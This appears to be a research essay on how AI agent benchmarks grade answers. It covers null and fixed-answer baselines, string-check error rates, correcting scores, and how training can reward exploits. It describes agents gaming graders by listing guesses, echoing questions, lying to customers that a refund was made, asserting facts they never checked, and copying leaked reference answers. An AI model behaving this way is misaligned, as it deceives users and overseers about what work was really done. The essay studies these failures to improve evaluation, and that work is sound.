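Language models often restate a question when they answer it. Zhu and colleagues report that the agent that got the trip to Logan airport wrong began its answer with "The duration required to first walk from". Those words come almost unchanged from the question, but the agent then added two travel times, so this was an ordinary full-sentence answer. Exact match would have failed even a correct total written in this style because of the repeated words.

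For most questions, a reader can tell an echo from an honest restatement by deleting the question's words from the answer. Nothing remains of an echo, while the Logan answer still contains "45 minutes" and "8 minutes".

This test does not work for comparison questions. "The Danube is longer than the Rhine" adds only the word "than" to the question but answers it completely. The false sentence "The Rhine is longer than the Danube" has the same words, and a substring check passes both.

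Substring checks fail on comparison questions even when no agent is trying to exploit them. An agent that always writes full sentences naming both options scores 100%, however often it is wrong, while an agent that submits only a name is graded on whether it chose correctly. A test author can prevent this by asking for something the question does not contain, such as the length of the longer river, or by telling the agent to give only the name and then using exact match.

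### "N/A" in WebArena

Zhou and colleagues included some impossible tasks in WebArena to see whether agents avoid making unfounded claims. The site may lack the information or a necessary function, or the user may lack permission. The reference answer for these tasks is "N/A", defined in the LLM judge's prompt as "not achievable".

A null agent passes 4.4% of WebArena, according to Zhu and colleagues. On tasks with the reference "N/A", the judge accepts an empty reply. The judge's prompt may contribute to this because it casts the agent as a student, and a student might naturally leave the line blank when a question has no answer.

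The success rates that Zhou and colleagues published imply that 36 of the 812 tasks, or 4.4%, are impossible. The null agent passes the same percentage of tasks, so it appears to pass all the impossible tasks and no others.

*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) gives a much higher count of 161 impossible tasks, and on that basis treats a missing answer as a legitimate outcome. This count can't be right for the original results. GPT-4 passed 77.78% of the impossible tasks in one setting, which would be 125 of the 161, but it passed only 95 tasks in total. The missing answers also came from tasks that require several correct elements, so those tasks presumably had answers.

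Zhou and colleagues tested their agents with and without an instruction to answer "N/A" when a task seems impossible. All three models reasoned step by step before acting. The task counts in this table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Agent | Told about "N/A"? | Impossible tasks passed (of 36) | Possible tasks passed (of 776) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null agent | – | 36 | 0 | 4.4% |
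| text-bison-001 | yes | 10 | 31 | 5.05% |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 3 | 47 | 6.16% |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | 21 | 50 | 8.75% |
| GPT-4 | no | 16 | 101 | 14.41% |
| GPT-4 | yes | 28 | 67 | 11.70% |

Google's text-bison-001 passed only five more tasks than the null agent. GPT-3.5 passed 21 more tasks when told about "N/A", 18 of them impossible, so most of its improvement came from giving up more often. The same instruction lowered GPT-4's score, because GPT-4 passed 12 more impossible tasks but 34 fewer possible ones.

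GPT-4 lost those tasks because it gave up too easily. With the instruction, it wrongly declared 54.9% of the possible tasks impossible. If that share applies to all 776 possible tasks, it gave up wrongly on about 426 tasks and correctly on 28, so only about 6% of its "impossible" verdicts were correct.

GPT-4 gave up on 77.78% of the impossible tasks, but also on 54.9% of the possible ones. The difference, about 23 percentage points, is a rough measure of how well it could tell impossible tasks from possible ones. The null agent gives up on every task, so its difference is 0.

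Those results date from 2023, and agents have improved a lot since then. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 67.2%, 70.4% and 73.9% for three sizes of a computer-use agent on ServiceNow's audited version of WebArena, which has a different checker. A null agent now scores far below current agents. But neighbouring sizes differ by only 3.2 and 3.5 points, less than the 4.4 points that the impossible tasks are worth on the original benchmark. Two agents that are equally good at browsing could differ by that much because one answers "N/A" more readily.

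### Doing nothing in τ-bench

The null agent does much better on τ-bench, where Zhu and colleagues found that it passes 38% of airline tasks and 6% of retail tasks. The reward depends on the final state of the database and on whether the agent's messages contain all the required strings, with no LLM judge.

An agent can even lie to the customer and pass. For example, a customer might ask for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent might reply "I have refunded your ticket" without touching the booking. The database is correctly unchanged and there is no string to look for in the reply, so the agent gets full marks.

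Zhu and colleagues point out that the null agent, which never replies, beats an agent based on GPT-4o on the airline tasks, by 38% to 35%. The null agent passes 19 of the 50 tasks and can never pass the other 31, which require an action or a specific answer. GPT-4o's 35% corresponds to an average of 17.5 tasks. Depending on how many of these were among the 19, it may have passed anywhere from none to more than half of the other 31. The overall scores therefore don't show that GPT-4o was worse at customer service, and subtracting 38 from its score wouldn't correct the comparison. Developers would need to report the two groups of tasks separately.

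Adding a required string to each refusal task would stop the null agent, but the string has to be one that an agent can't produce by default. If it were "non-refundable", an agent could pass by telling every customer that their ticket is non-refundable. A detail from the booking, such as the fare class, would be better, as long as the customer asks for it.

### What should count as success on an impossible task?

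The least demanding standard requires only the right label, such as "N/A". This is easy to grade and makes the agent's conclusion unambiguous. But an agent that gives up at once gets the same credit as one that searches the whole site, because both return the same answer.

Test authors can make the label more informative by pairing each impossible task with a similar possible one. WebArena already has some near-pairs because its instructions come from templates. For example, one task asks for all international airports within 50 km of Carnegie Mellon University by car, and another asks for those within 5 km. Pittsburgh's airport is within 50 km but not 5 km. An agent that always answers "none" passes only the second task, so it would score 0 on the pair if the benchmark gave credit only for passing both.

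A stricter check requires the agent to say why a task is impossible. The reason helps the user decide what to do next more than a bare label would, such as looking elsewhere if the shop lists no phone number or asking an administrator if they don't have permission. ServiceNow moves in this direction by having agents report a status code. A reason is only slightly harder to guess than a label, because "The site does not provide this" fits many impossible tasks and an agent could submit it without looking.

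The strictest check would require evidence in the log that the agent looked for the answer. For example, a grader could require that the agent opened the shop's contact page, or retrieved the customer's booking before refusing a refund. This catches the null agent and any agent that gives a stock phrase. However, the test author then has to decide in advance which steps count as looking, which outcome checks were meant to avoid. An agent can also open the right page and ignore the information on it.

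Even a real search that finds nothing does not prove that a task is impossible. In *VisualWebArena* (2024), a benchmark of web tasks that involve images, seven college students tried 230 of the tasks and passed 88.7%. Some of their failures were on tasks that required an exhaustive search, such as finding the post with a particular image. The students often searched for 5 to 10 minutes, failed to find it and wrongly assumed that the task was unachievable.

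The best standard depends on how much evidence a single page can provide. A booking record shows whether a ticket is refundable, so a check can reasonably require the agent to have retrieved it. Paired questions are a better test for tasks such as finding out whether a forum contains a certain image, which no single page can show. They measure whether the agent gives up in the right cases without prescribing how it should search.

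Tasks can also become impossible by accident, for example when a live site breaks. *Our Browser Agent Evaluation System*, by the browsing-agent developer Browser Use, describes an LLM judge that flags impossible tasks separately from its pass/fail verdict. Developers can then find and remove broken tasks without giving agents credit for failing to complete them.

### Trivial agents as baselines

A test author can find most of these problems by running agents with no knowledge of the task, then examining any task those agents pass.

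| Agent | What it submits | What a pass can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Null agent | nothing | an empty reference, a correct final state identical to the starting state, or a judge that accepts blank answers |
| Fixed-answer agent | the same text every time, such as "N/A" or "yes" | a default label, or one answer that is right too often |
| Question-echo agent | the instruction | a reference that occurs in the instruction |

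Running only one of these agents is not enough. If WebArena's judge rejected blank replies, the null agent's score would fall to 0, but an agent that always submits "N/A" would still pass the 36 impossible tasks. Neither agent would reveal that a comparison question contains its own answer.

The fixed-answer agent can also reveal that too many questions have the same answer. In five of WebArena's first 100 tasks, the question is whether some place in Pittsburgh is reachable by car within an hour. All five trips start in the city or at its airport, so the answer is probably "yes" every time. To find the most successful fixed answer, a developer can try every stored reference on every task. For 812 tasks with one reference each, that takes about 660,000 comparisons, which is quick if the program only compares strings. With an LLM judge it would be expensive, so it makes more sense to try just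 a few likely answers.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers publish the results of trivial agents. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA got the point for this, and that was generous, because GAIA's baseline is a search engine that returns information relevant to the question. Its score shows how well a simple search does, but not what an agent can score with a blank or a stock phrase.

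Wang and colleagues make a related recommendation in their own checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. The last of its seven categories covers adversarial smoke tests, which are quick attempts to break the grading before the benchmark's release. Running a null agent is among the easiest of these tests.

Developers need not remove every task that a trivial agent passes. A yes-or-no question may be worth asking even though a fixed "yes" is often right. If developers removed every task where refusing is correct, their benchmark would no longer penalize an agent that invents a phone number for a shop that lists none. It makes more sense to keep these tasks, report their results separately, and publish how often each agent refuses when it should have answered.

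## How often the checks are wrong, and what that does to a score

A null agent can only show whether a check passes an empty answer. To measure how often the check misjudges ordinary answers, people have to regrade real answers and compare their grades with the program's, as Zanoli and colleagues did for database columns. This comparison gives the check's false-positive rate *a*, the share of wrong answers that it passes, and its false-negative rate *b*, the share of right answers that it fails.

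### From the true success rate to the score

If an agent gets a share *s* of the tasks right, its observed score is

score = *s*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*a*

The first term counts the right answers that pass and the second counts the wrong ones that pass. Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (score − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

Suppose an agent scores 50% under a check that passes 5% of wrong answers (*a*) and fails 20% of right ones (*b*). Its true success rate is (0.50 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.20), or 60%. Out of 100 tasks, the agent got 60 right, and the check passed 48 of those and 2 of the 40 wrong answers.

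The same check can overstate a weak agent's score and understate a strong agent's. With these error rates, an agent that gets 10% of tasks right scores 12.5%, and one that gets 90% right scores 72.5%. The errors cancel when the true success rate *s* equals *a* / (*a* + *b*), which is 20% here. The check also shrinks every gap between agents by the factor 1 − *a* − *b*, so a true difference of 10 points is measured as 7.5.

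The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If *b* is between 15% and 25%, the true rate behind the 50% score could be anywhere from 56% to 64%.

### Using published precision and recall

Researchers usually publish precision and recall instead of *a* and *b*. For a check, precision is the share of passing answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that pass, or 1 − *b*. The right answers that pass make up score × precision of all tasks, and also *s* × recall, so

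*s* = score × precision / recall

In the example, precision is 48/50, or 96%, and recall is 80%. The formula gives 0.50 × 0.96 / 0.80, which is again 60%.

Precision depends on the agent's success rate, even when *a* and *b* stay the same. For the agent that gets 10% of tasks right, the check passes 8 right answers and 4.5 wrong ones per 100 tasks, so precision falls to 64%. A published precision is therefore safe to use only for the runs it was measured on, or for agents with a similar success rate.

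Developers who can afford some human grading can correct a score without these rates by having people regrade random samples of the passes and failures. If the score is 50%, and the graders find that 96% of the sampled passes and 24% of the sampled failures are correct answers, the estimated true rate is 0.50 × 0.96 + 0.50 × 0.24 = 60%.

A correction can also move a score in the wrong direction. Zhu and colleagues give an example of good reporting in which they adjust scores on BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, because a share *e* = 11.65% of its reference queries are wrong. They estimate the true rate as *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × score, which turns a score of 70% into 65%. This is valid if 11.65% of the passes and 11.65% of the failures are wrong. But when the reference is wrong, a right answer usually fails, and a wrong answer rarely passes unless the agent repeats the annotator's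 mistake. So *b*, the share of right answers that fail, is about 11.65%, and *a*, the share of wrong answers that pass, is close to 0. A score of 70% would then mean a true rate of about 79%.

### Experts regrade 1,302 runs

*AgentRewardBench*, published in April 2025, measured precision and recall for web agents. It collected 1,302 trajectories, which are recordings of an agent's screenshots, actions and reasoning, on 351 tasks. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-VL. The tasks came from five benchmarks:

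- WebArena
- VisualWebArena, where Llama-3.3-70B did not take part because it cannot read images
- AssistantBench, whose tasks require searching the live web
- WorkArena, with basic tasks on ServiceNow's workplace software
- WorkArena++, with more complex tasks on the same software

Six researchers who work on web agents judged whether each run had achieved its goal. A second annotator labelled GPT-4o's WebArena runs and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

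The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so they failed 44% of the runs that the experts considered successful. Dividing precision by recall shows that the experts counted about 150 successes for every 100 that the rules reported. On WebArena alone, precision was 79.0% and recall 53.8%, or about 147 successes for every 100 reported.

The table compares the rules with some of the language-model judges tested on the same runs. These judges saw the task and a record of the run but no reference answer, so grading was harder for them than for WebArena's fuzzy match. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the success rate each grader would report, as a percentage of the experts' rate.

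| Grader | Precision | Recall | Reported success relative to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67% |
| AER-C (GPT-4o with a caption of the final page) | 67.7% | 71.9% | 106% |
| GPT-4o with the final page's accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 119% |
| Qwen2.5-VL with the final page's accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% | 140% |
| NNetNav (Llama 3.3 with a summary of page changes) | 52.5% | 82.4% | 157% |

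AER-C comes closest to the experts' total, but almost a third of the runs it passed were failures, and it rejected 28% of the successes. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled, so a developer who wants an average score might accept them, but someone who wants to know which tasks an agent can do would be misled about many of them.

Some of the rules' apparent errors are probably mistakes by the experts who labelled the runs. Experts disagreed on about one in ten of the runs that two people labelled, and an expert who doesn't recompute a total may accept an answer that the reference correctly rejects. The experts may also have forgiven format errors that a test author would count as failures, which would raise the false-negative rate even though the program worked as intended.

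Researchers should not assume that rule-based checks are correct when they use them to test other graders. *AgentRewardBench* cites earlier work in which the best language-model judge agreed with WebArena's rules on 80.6% of runs. If those rules often reject successful runs, some of the judge's apparent mistakes were correct verdicts.

### Are the answer strings to blame?

The figures of 79.0% and 53.8% combine errors in checking answer strings with errors in checking page state, and the published results do not separate them. A WebArena run can fail because the final answer has the wrong wording, the agent ended on an unexpected page, or the rule did not account for a valid change to the site.

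The rules' precision was 100% on WorkArena and only 25% on AssistantBench, where the agent has to find an answer on the web. But AssistantBench contributed just 33 tasks and few runs succeeded, so the 25% may be based on a handful of passes, and the comparison is inconclusive.

State checks can produce false negatives even when no string matching is involved. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) audited OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer tasks that scripts grade by inspecting the final state, using runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team reviewed every run the scripts had accepted and found no false positives. Two annotators then reviewed the rejected runs. One found 37 successes and the other found 35, and they agreed on 34. Most of these false negatives arose because a task had several valid solutions or an ambiguous description.

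An outdated state check can have the same effect. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in the original OSWorld no longer worked because live websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. They estimate that this lowered one agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 points. The broken tasks make up about 28% of the set, so the estimate holds only if the agent would otherwise have completed nearly all of them.

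*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* also reports both sources of false negatives. Its reviewers changed a fail to a pass when a right answer had been rejected over strict formatting or when the final rule had missed a successful change to a site. In other runs, the agent reached a valid result but submitted it in an incompatible way. The audit doesn't count these cases separately, so its results don't show how many would pass with a better string comparison.

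### How WebArena can overstate and understate success

Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena overstates agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2%. They attribute this to the substring check and the language-model judge, but do not show how they calculated the range.

This seems to contradict *AgentRewardBench*, where the same benchmark's rules undercount successes by about a third. But Zhu and colleagues looked for wrong answers that pass, while the experts also found right answers that fail. The two effects enter the score separately:

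score − *s* = (1 − *s*)*a* − *sb*

Suppose WebArena's rules pass 25 of 100 runs, with the precision and recall reported in *AgentRewardBench*. About 20 of those passes are right and 5 are wrong. At a recall of 53.8%, the agent actually succeeded in about 37 runs, so the rules failed about 17 successful ones. The 5 false passes raise the score by about 5 points, which is near the top of Zhu and colleagues' range if they meant percentage points. The false failures lower it by about 17 points, so the score is about 12 points too low overall.

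Fixing only the false passes would lower this score from 25% to 20%, further from the truth. Fixing only the false failures would raise it to 42%, 5 points too high. The WebArena-Lite audit corrected only false failures, because its reviewers rechecked only failed runs. In its best setting, the original evaluator passed 51 of 165 runs and the reviewers added 12, for a corrected score of 38.2%. If only 79% of the original 51 passes were right, the true rate would be about 32%, close to the uncorrected 30.9%. The actual share is unknown, so it is safer to read 38.2% as an upper estimate.

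### A check with no errors in 200 answers

String checks can also be very accurate. In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) tested how easily an attacker can make language models answer factual questions wrongly, for example by inserting a false statement before the question. They used a substring check to grade answers to questions from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, then reviewed 200 randomly chosen verdicts by hand and found every one correct.

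The conditions were close to ideal for substring matching, because models rarely wrote the kind of answer that exposes its weaknesses. The prompt limited answers to one to three words, which left little room for lists, explanations or negations. Most reference answers were a single name or place, and a wrong answer was usually a completely different one. For example, one question asks where in England Judi Dench was born. The reference answer is "York", and the wrong answer is "Birmingham".

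If a check makes no errors on 200 answers, its error rate on similar answers is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. If half of the 200 were right and half wrong, the limits on *a* and *b* would be about 3% each.

The selection of questions may also have reduced the check's errors. Fastowski and colleagues attacked a model only on questions it had already answered correctly. If the model habitually answered a question with a valid alias that the check rejected, that question had probably already been excluded. The audit is therefore good evidence that the check suited this experiment, but weaker evidence that it would suit a new set of questions.

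This and the web-agent results suggest that the kind of answer matters as much as the kind of comparison. A developer using a substring check can get much of this accuracy by asking for a short answer and choosing questions whose likely wrong answers look nothing like the right one.

### When errors change a ranking

If a check has the same error rates *a* and *b* for two agents, and *a* + *b* is below 1, its errors shrink the gap between the agents' scores but do not reverse their expected order. The order can reverse if the error rates differ between the agents, perhaps because one submits bare values and the other writes sentences.

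Suppose one agent gets 70% of tasks right and the check fails 10% of its right answers. A second agent gets 75% right, but its wording matches the reference answers less often, so the check fails 20% of its right answers. If the check also passes 5% of each agent's wrong answers, the first agent scores 64.5% and the second 61.3%, even though the second gets more tasks right.

*AgentRewardBench* contains a reversal of this kind: GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL swap places depending on whether experts or rules measure their success.

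The WebArena-Lite audit shows how much error rates can vary even for a single model. It ran GPT 5.5 with a memory aid that records progress after each step, and varied whether the model had a written guide to the procedure and whether the limit was 15 or 25 steps. The last column is calculated from the published counts, on the assumption that the original passes are correct.

| GPT 5.5 setting | Original passes (of 165) | After human review | Right runs that the evaluator failed |
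|---|---|---|---|
| Memory aid, 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 15.5% |
| Memory aid and guide, 15 steps | 49 | 61 | 19.7% |
| Memory aid, 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 24.6% |
| Memory aid and guide, 25 steps | 51 | 63 | 19.0% |

At 15 steps, the agent's original score is the same with and without the guide, but after review it is three tasks higher with the guide. Without the guide, allowing 10 more steps seems to lower the score by six tasks, but after review the drop is only one task. A developer who relied on the original scores might have shortened the runs to fix a problem that was mostly in the grading.

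The corrected order isn't certain either, because the guide's advantage is not statistically significant at 15 or 25 steps. With only about 60 right runs per setting, chance alone could produce the spread in the last column.

The best WebArena scores are now close enough for such differences to matter. On Steel.dev's leaderboard of published results, the top four as of late 2026 are WebTactix at 74.3%, OpAgent at 71.6%, ColorBrowserAgent at 71.2%, and Claude Code with the GBOX browsing tool at 68.0%. WebTactix's figure leaves out 13 tasks. If all 812 tasks are counted, its 594 passes come to 73.2%, and its lead over OpAgent falls from 2.7 points to 1.6.

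At this level, a small difference in *b* can change the order. If an agent gets 90% of tasks right, each percentage point of *b* lowers its score by 0.9 points. A difference in *b* of less than two points could therefore explain WebTactix's lead over OpAgent, and a difference of about six points could explain its lead over the fourth system. The settings in the WebArena-Lite audit differ by up to nine points. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, since a score of 73% on 812 tasks has a standard error of about 1.6 points. These results place the four systems in the same range but can't establish which is best.

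Published scores don't all come from the same check. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on an agent for web and computer tasks, graded its WebArena answers by a majority vote of five GPT 4.1 judges. If each judge erred independently on 10% of answers, the majority would be wrong on about 1%. But five copies of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the real improvement is likely smaller. Even with voting, the score isn't comparable with one from exact and substring matching, because the two checks have different values of *a* and *b*.

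The error rates from *AgentRewardBench* cannot be used to correct current scores. A check that failed 46% of an agent's right answers could not give it a score above 53.8%, and the leading agents now score far higher. For an agent that scores 73%, *b*, the share of right answers that the check fails, can be at most 27%. Newer agents may write answers in the form that the checks expect, and some developers encourage this with extra instructions. *Surfer 2*, for instance, added short prompts for each category of task.

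An agent's score can rise because it formats its answers better, even if it browses no better. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a memory of lessons from earlier tasks, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on 764 WebArena tasks from 64.2% to 72.9%. The same gain would appear if the agent had learned only how to phrase its answers and *b*, the share of right answers marked wrong, had fallen from 20% to about 9%.

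There is some evidence against that explanation. Song and colleagues also tested two other memory methods, which received the official verdicts and reference answers while building their memories, and these scored 64.0% and 64.4%. Access to the grading alone therefore didn't help. Regrading a sample of failures with and without the memory would test the explanation directly.

### Error rates do not cover answers written to pass

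The false-positive rate is an average over the wrong answers that agents happened to give. If wrong answers of type *w* make up a share *f*(*w*) of all wrong answers, and the check passes a share *p*(*w*) of that type, then

*a* = Σ *f*(*w*) *p*(*w*)

A type of wrong answer that always passes adds almost nothing to *a* if agents almost never write it. When the reference is "York", a substring check rejects "Birmingham" but accepts "Birmingham, York or Leeds". If one wrong answer in a thousand is a list that includes the reference, such lists add 0.1 percentage points to *a*, but an agent that always submits one has a false-positive rate of 100%.

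The 200 correct verdicts don't show how well the check handles answer listing. The models were told to write at most three words, so the sample probably contained no long lists. Auditing a million similar answers would give a more precise estimate of *a*, but only for answers of that kind.

Correcting a score with an ordinary error rate gives the wrong result when the agent games the check. The agent in the earlier example gets 60% of tasks right and scores 50% under a check with *a* = 5% and *b* = 20%. If it starts submitting a list of candidates whenever it can't find the answer, and 15% of its wrong answers then pass, its score rises to 54%. Correcting that score with the published error rates gives an estimated true rate of 65%, although the agent still finds the answer on only 60% of tasks.

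Only a check's rules can guarantee a limit on which wrong answers pass. If the reference is correct, no wrong answer can pass a plain equality check. When the check normalizes text first, a wrong answer passes only if normalization makes it identical to the reference, and developers can look for such answers in advance. A substring check has no such limit, because an answer can contain the reference alongside any other text. Nobody can list the wrong answers a language-model judge would accept, so developers have to search for them by attacking the judge, and a failed search doesn't prove that none exist.

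## Whether agents exploit these checks in ordinary runs and in training

The text that lists every integer from 0 to 999 passes 52 WebArena tasks, but it came from a coding agent that Wang and colleagues had set to look for exploits. An agent trying to count a customer's cancelled orders may never write anything like it.

One answer and one run of the grading program are enough to show that an exploit exists. To show that agents benefit from it in ordinary runs, someone has to read the answers that passed and count those that passed only because of a list, an echo or a stray number. This count doesn't depend on whether the agent meant to exploit the check. If training favors the exploit, it should become more common as training goes on, and more so under a loose check than under a strict one. The comparison with a strict check is needed because answers can also get longer for unrelated reasons.

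Wang and colleagues claim that exploits exist, but state that they did not show frontier models using them in normal evaluation runs and that some might be hard for models to construct. BenchJack reads the grader's source code, while an agent in an ordinary run sees a task and some web pages. The list of integers is easy to type, but an agent has no reason to type it unless it has learned or guessed that the grader ignores extra text. It might have learned this from WebArena's code, which is public and could be in a model's training data.

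The evidence cited for concern comes mostly from programming tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, saw o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet game the scoring in more than 30% of evaluation runs. Another model, IQuest-Coder-V1, got about a quarter of its correct answers on a software-repair benchmark by copying the fixes from the project's history. A coding agent can often inspect files, run tests and try again. A web agent usually submits its answer once and isn't told whether it was correct, so it has little chance to discover what the grader accepts. The 30% figure therefore can't be applied to web tasks.

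Loose string matching was a minor exploit among those BenchJack found. BenchJack got a near-perfect score on the original WebArena using reference answers that an agent could open as local files in its browser, and a copied reference answer passes even the strictest string check. Wang and colleagues rate weak string matching among the least severe of their eight classes of flaw.

### What agents did in ordinary runs

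The best evidence on ordinary runs comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models on nine benchmarks. A language model then searched 2,184 of the transcripts, about a tenth of the total, for shortcuts and mistakes. These transcripts came from four benchmarks, which did not include GAIA.

The most relevant of the four is AssistantBench, where the agent browses the live web and submits a short answer. The team used 33 of its tasks and 12 model settings, which makes about 400 runs. GPT-5 flagged runs in which the agent gave an answer without having found the evidence for it. In the published example, the agent finds the closest bar and then asserts that it is wheelchair accessible without checking any source. (The printed rule asks for answers *with* all the necessary evidence, but the example makes it clear that this is a slip.)

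GPT-5 flagged 67.0% of failed answers and 44.7% of successful ones, excluding runs in which the agent declined to answer. So in almost half of the successes, the agent seems to have asserted something it had not established. Human reviewers checked 49 of the flagged runs and agreed with 87% of the flags. If that rate holds for the successes, the share of successes with such assertions is about 39%, plus any that GPT-5 missed.

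These lucky passes are failures of task validity, since the agent passed without doing the search that the task was meant to test. They are not false positives, because the submitted answer was close enough to the reference to count as a success, and stricter string matching would also pass most of them.

The scoring encourages agents to guess when they run out of leads, because a blank answer and a wrong answer both score 0. One agent that needed ten years of snowfall data found only some of the years and reported its result as if it had them all. Another, blocked from a review site, answered from what it called "external knowledge". The benchmark tells agents not to guess, but this instruction lowered the accuracy of models that followed it. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but withheld an answer because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient.

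The team also found eight cases, about 2% of the AssistantBench runs, in which an agent came across the reference answer on Hugging Face or in a paper. In two of the three examples the team describes, the agent noticed the answer but continued without using it.

Other agents lost credit because of the form of their answers. In AssistantBench, an agent is supposed to return an empty string when it can't find the information, but the software around the agent included an instruction to write an answer and set a "success" field to false. Some agents followed that instruction and explained at length why they could not answer. The grader treated each explanation as an attempted answer and marked it wrong, which lowered the measured precision of agents that had honestly declined to answer.

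On CORE-Bench, where agents rerun the code of scientific papers and answer questions about the results, GPT-5 flagged wrong field names or data types in 62.8% of failed runs and 28.1% of successful ones. This may not mean that many correct answers were rejected, because the log doesn't show whether the values in those files were right. The flags on successful runs also suggest that GPT-5 flagged harmless deviations, since a file with a wrong field name should have failed. The team had people check other flags, but not this one.

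*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes no agent that listed candidates or echoed the question, but this is weak evidence that agents don't do it. The instructions for finding cheating on AssistantBench mention leaked answers, benchmark-specific hacks and manipulation of the evaluator, and a reader following them could easily overlook an answer like "41, 42 or 43". Of the four benchmarks, only τ-bench searches an agent's messages for required strings, and the instructions for spotting mistakes on it concern the agent's last action in the database, not the numbers it gave the customer.

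Gupta and colleagues made the closest observation. They found wrong extra items in about 10 to 21% of complete answers, but their questions asked for sets, where an extra item may be an honest mistake. A direct count for single-answer questions would take little work because the leaderboard's logs are public. If 1% of runs contained a list of guesses, carefully reading 300 transcripts would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

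### How a pass becomes a reward

An agent can learn to exploit a grader during training without knowing anything about how the grader works. In a common method, the model attempts each question several times, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. It then makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and that of below-average attempts less likely. The update applies to everything the model wrote in an attempt, including its searches, its reasoning and the wording of its final answer, because the reward doesn't indicate which part earned it.

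Suppose the reward is a required-substring check, which never penalizes extra text. The model usually submits one candidate and passes 50% of the time. In 1% of its attempts it happens to mention its second choice too, and those attempts pass 58% of the time. They get more reward on average, so training makes them more common. Answers also get longer as a side effect, because a longer answer has more chances to contain the reference.

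How far this goes depends on a brake that many training methods include. They maximize the expected reward minus *β* times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). If the model has only these two ways of answering, the share *q* of two-candidate answers that maximizes this quantity satisfies

*q* / (1 − *q*) = *q*₀ / (1 − *q*₀) × exp(*d* / *β*)

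where *q*₀ is the starting share and *d* the difference in pass rates. In the example, *q*₀ is 1% and *d* is 0.08. With *β* = 0.1, the share rises only to 2.2%. With *β* = 0.01, it rises to 97%. The same flaw in the check can therefore stay invisible in one training run and take over another. A model that never writes a second candidate (*q*₀ = 0) can't learn the habit from this reward at all.

Exact match reverses the sign of *d*. The two-candidate answer never passes, so the model learns to avoid it.

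### A puzzle in ZeroSearch

In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report what looks like this drift. They train a search agent on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using a second language model in place of a search engine to save the cost of real searches. In preliminary experiments they used exact match as the reward, and they report that the model's answers became "excessively long" because a longer answer was more likely to contain the right one. They switched to token F1, which lowers the reward for every extra word.

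The report of long answers is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of exact match. In evaluation, an answer counts as correct if its normalized form equals a normalized reference, so a longer text that contains the correct answer gets no credit. If the reference is "Beijing", the answer "Beijing or Shanghai" fails, just as "Shanghai" does.

There are several ways to explain it:

- The reward in the preliminary experiments was really an inclusion test under the name of exact match. This fits the wording best, and the name "fuzzy match" already covers checks that work in quite different ways.
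- The long texts were the model's whole responses, including its reasoning, and not the final answers. Equality puts no limit on the length of the reasoning.
- The model wrote long answers from the start, and training failed to correct them. If all attempts at a question score 0, none is above average and the reward gives the model no reason to change. The answers would then be long without having been rewarded for it.

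If the training logs contain even one rewarded final answer with extra words left after normalization, the check did not require equality. Sun and colleagues mention the problem in passing, without giving lengths or scores, so it is best read as an anecdote about a reward whose exact rule is uncertain.

*Search-R1* (2025), another search agent, gives a reason to doubt that exact match was at fault. The paper describes its reward as simple and outcome-based, and a survey of search agents lists it as exact match. *Search-R1* reports gains of 41% with a larger model and 20% with a smaller one over several methods that retrieve documents without this training. Sun and colleagues took their exact-match evaluation from *Search-R1*, and a model that had learned to pad its answers would score very badly on it.

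The results in *ZeroSearch* don't show which reward works better, because every trained system in the main results had the same one. Sun and colleagues retrained *Search-R1* with token F1 to make the comparison fair. Their best 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.9% under exact match on seven question sets. A list of guesses fails exact match, so the mild incentive to list guesses under token F1 could have affected at most the other 59% of the model's answers.

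### When the check rejects a right answer

False negatives harm training in a different way, by penalizing correct answers. Suppose the reference is "63 minutes" and the model makes eight attempts. Four find the right time, but three of those write "63 min" and only one writes "63 minutes". Under exact match, the average reward is 1/8, or 0.125. If training subtracts that average from each reward, the accepted attempt gets +0.875 and the other seven get −0.125, so the three successful searches that wrote "63 min" are discouraged as much as the four that failed.

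If all four correct attempts had written "63 min", every reward would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the question. A developer looking at the rewards would conclude that the question is too hard.

String checks reject particular wordings, so a model can learn which wordings pass. Random errors are less harmful. A check that randomly passes 5% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones still rewards better searching, because the average reward gap between right and wrong answers is 75% of what a perfect check would give.

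If a model trained with that check gets 60% of its questions right and then learns only the accepted phrasing, *b* falls from 20% to 0 and its average reward rises by 12 points. To gain as much through better searching alone, it would have to get another 16% of the questions right. Phrasing is probably easier to learn, since the same habit ("write the full unit", "leave out the article") helps on many questions.

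Some of these habits are harmless, and users may even like them, since a short answer with its full unit is easy to read. But exact match also discourages answers like "about 63 minutes, depending on traffic", links to sources, and any admission of doubt in the final answer. A model trained with exact match may also give bare, confident answers to users who need the caveat.

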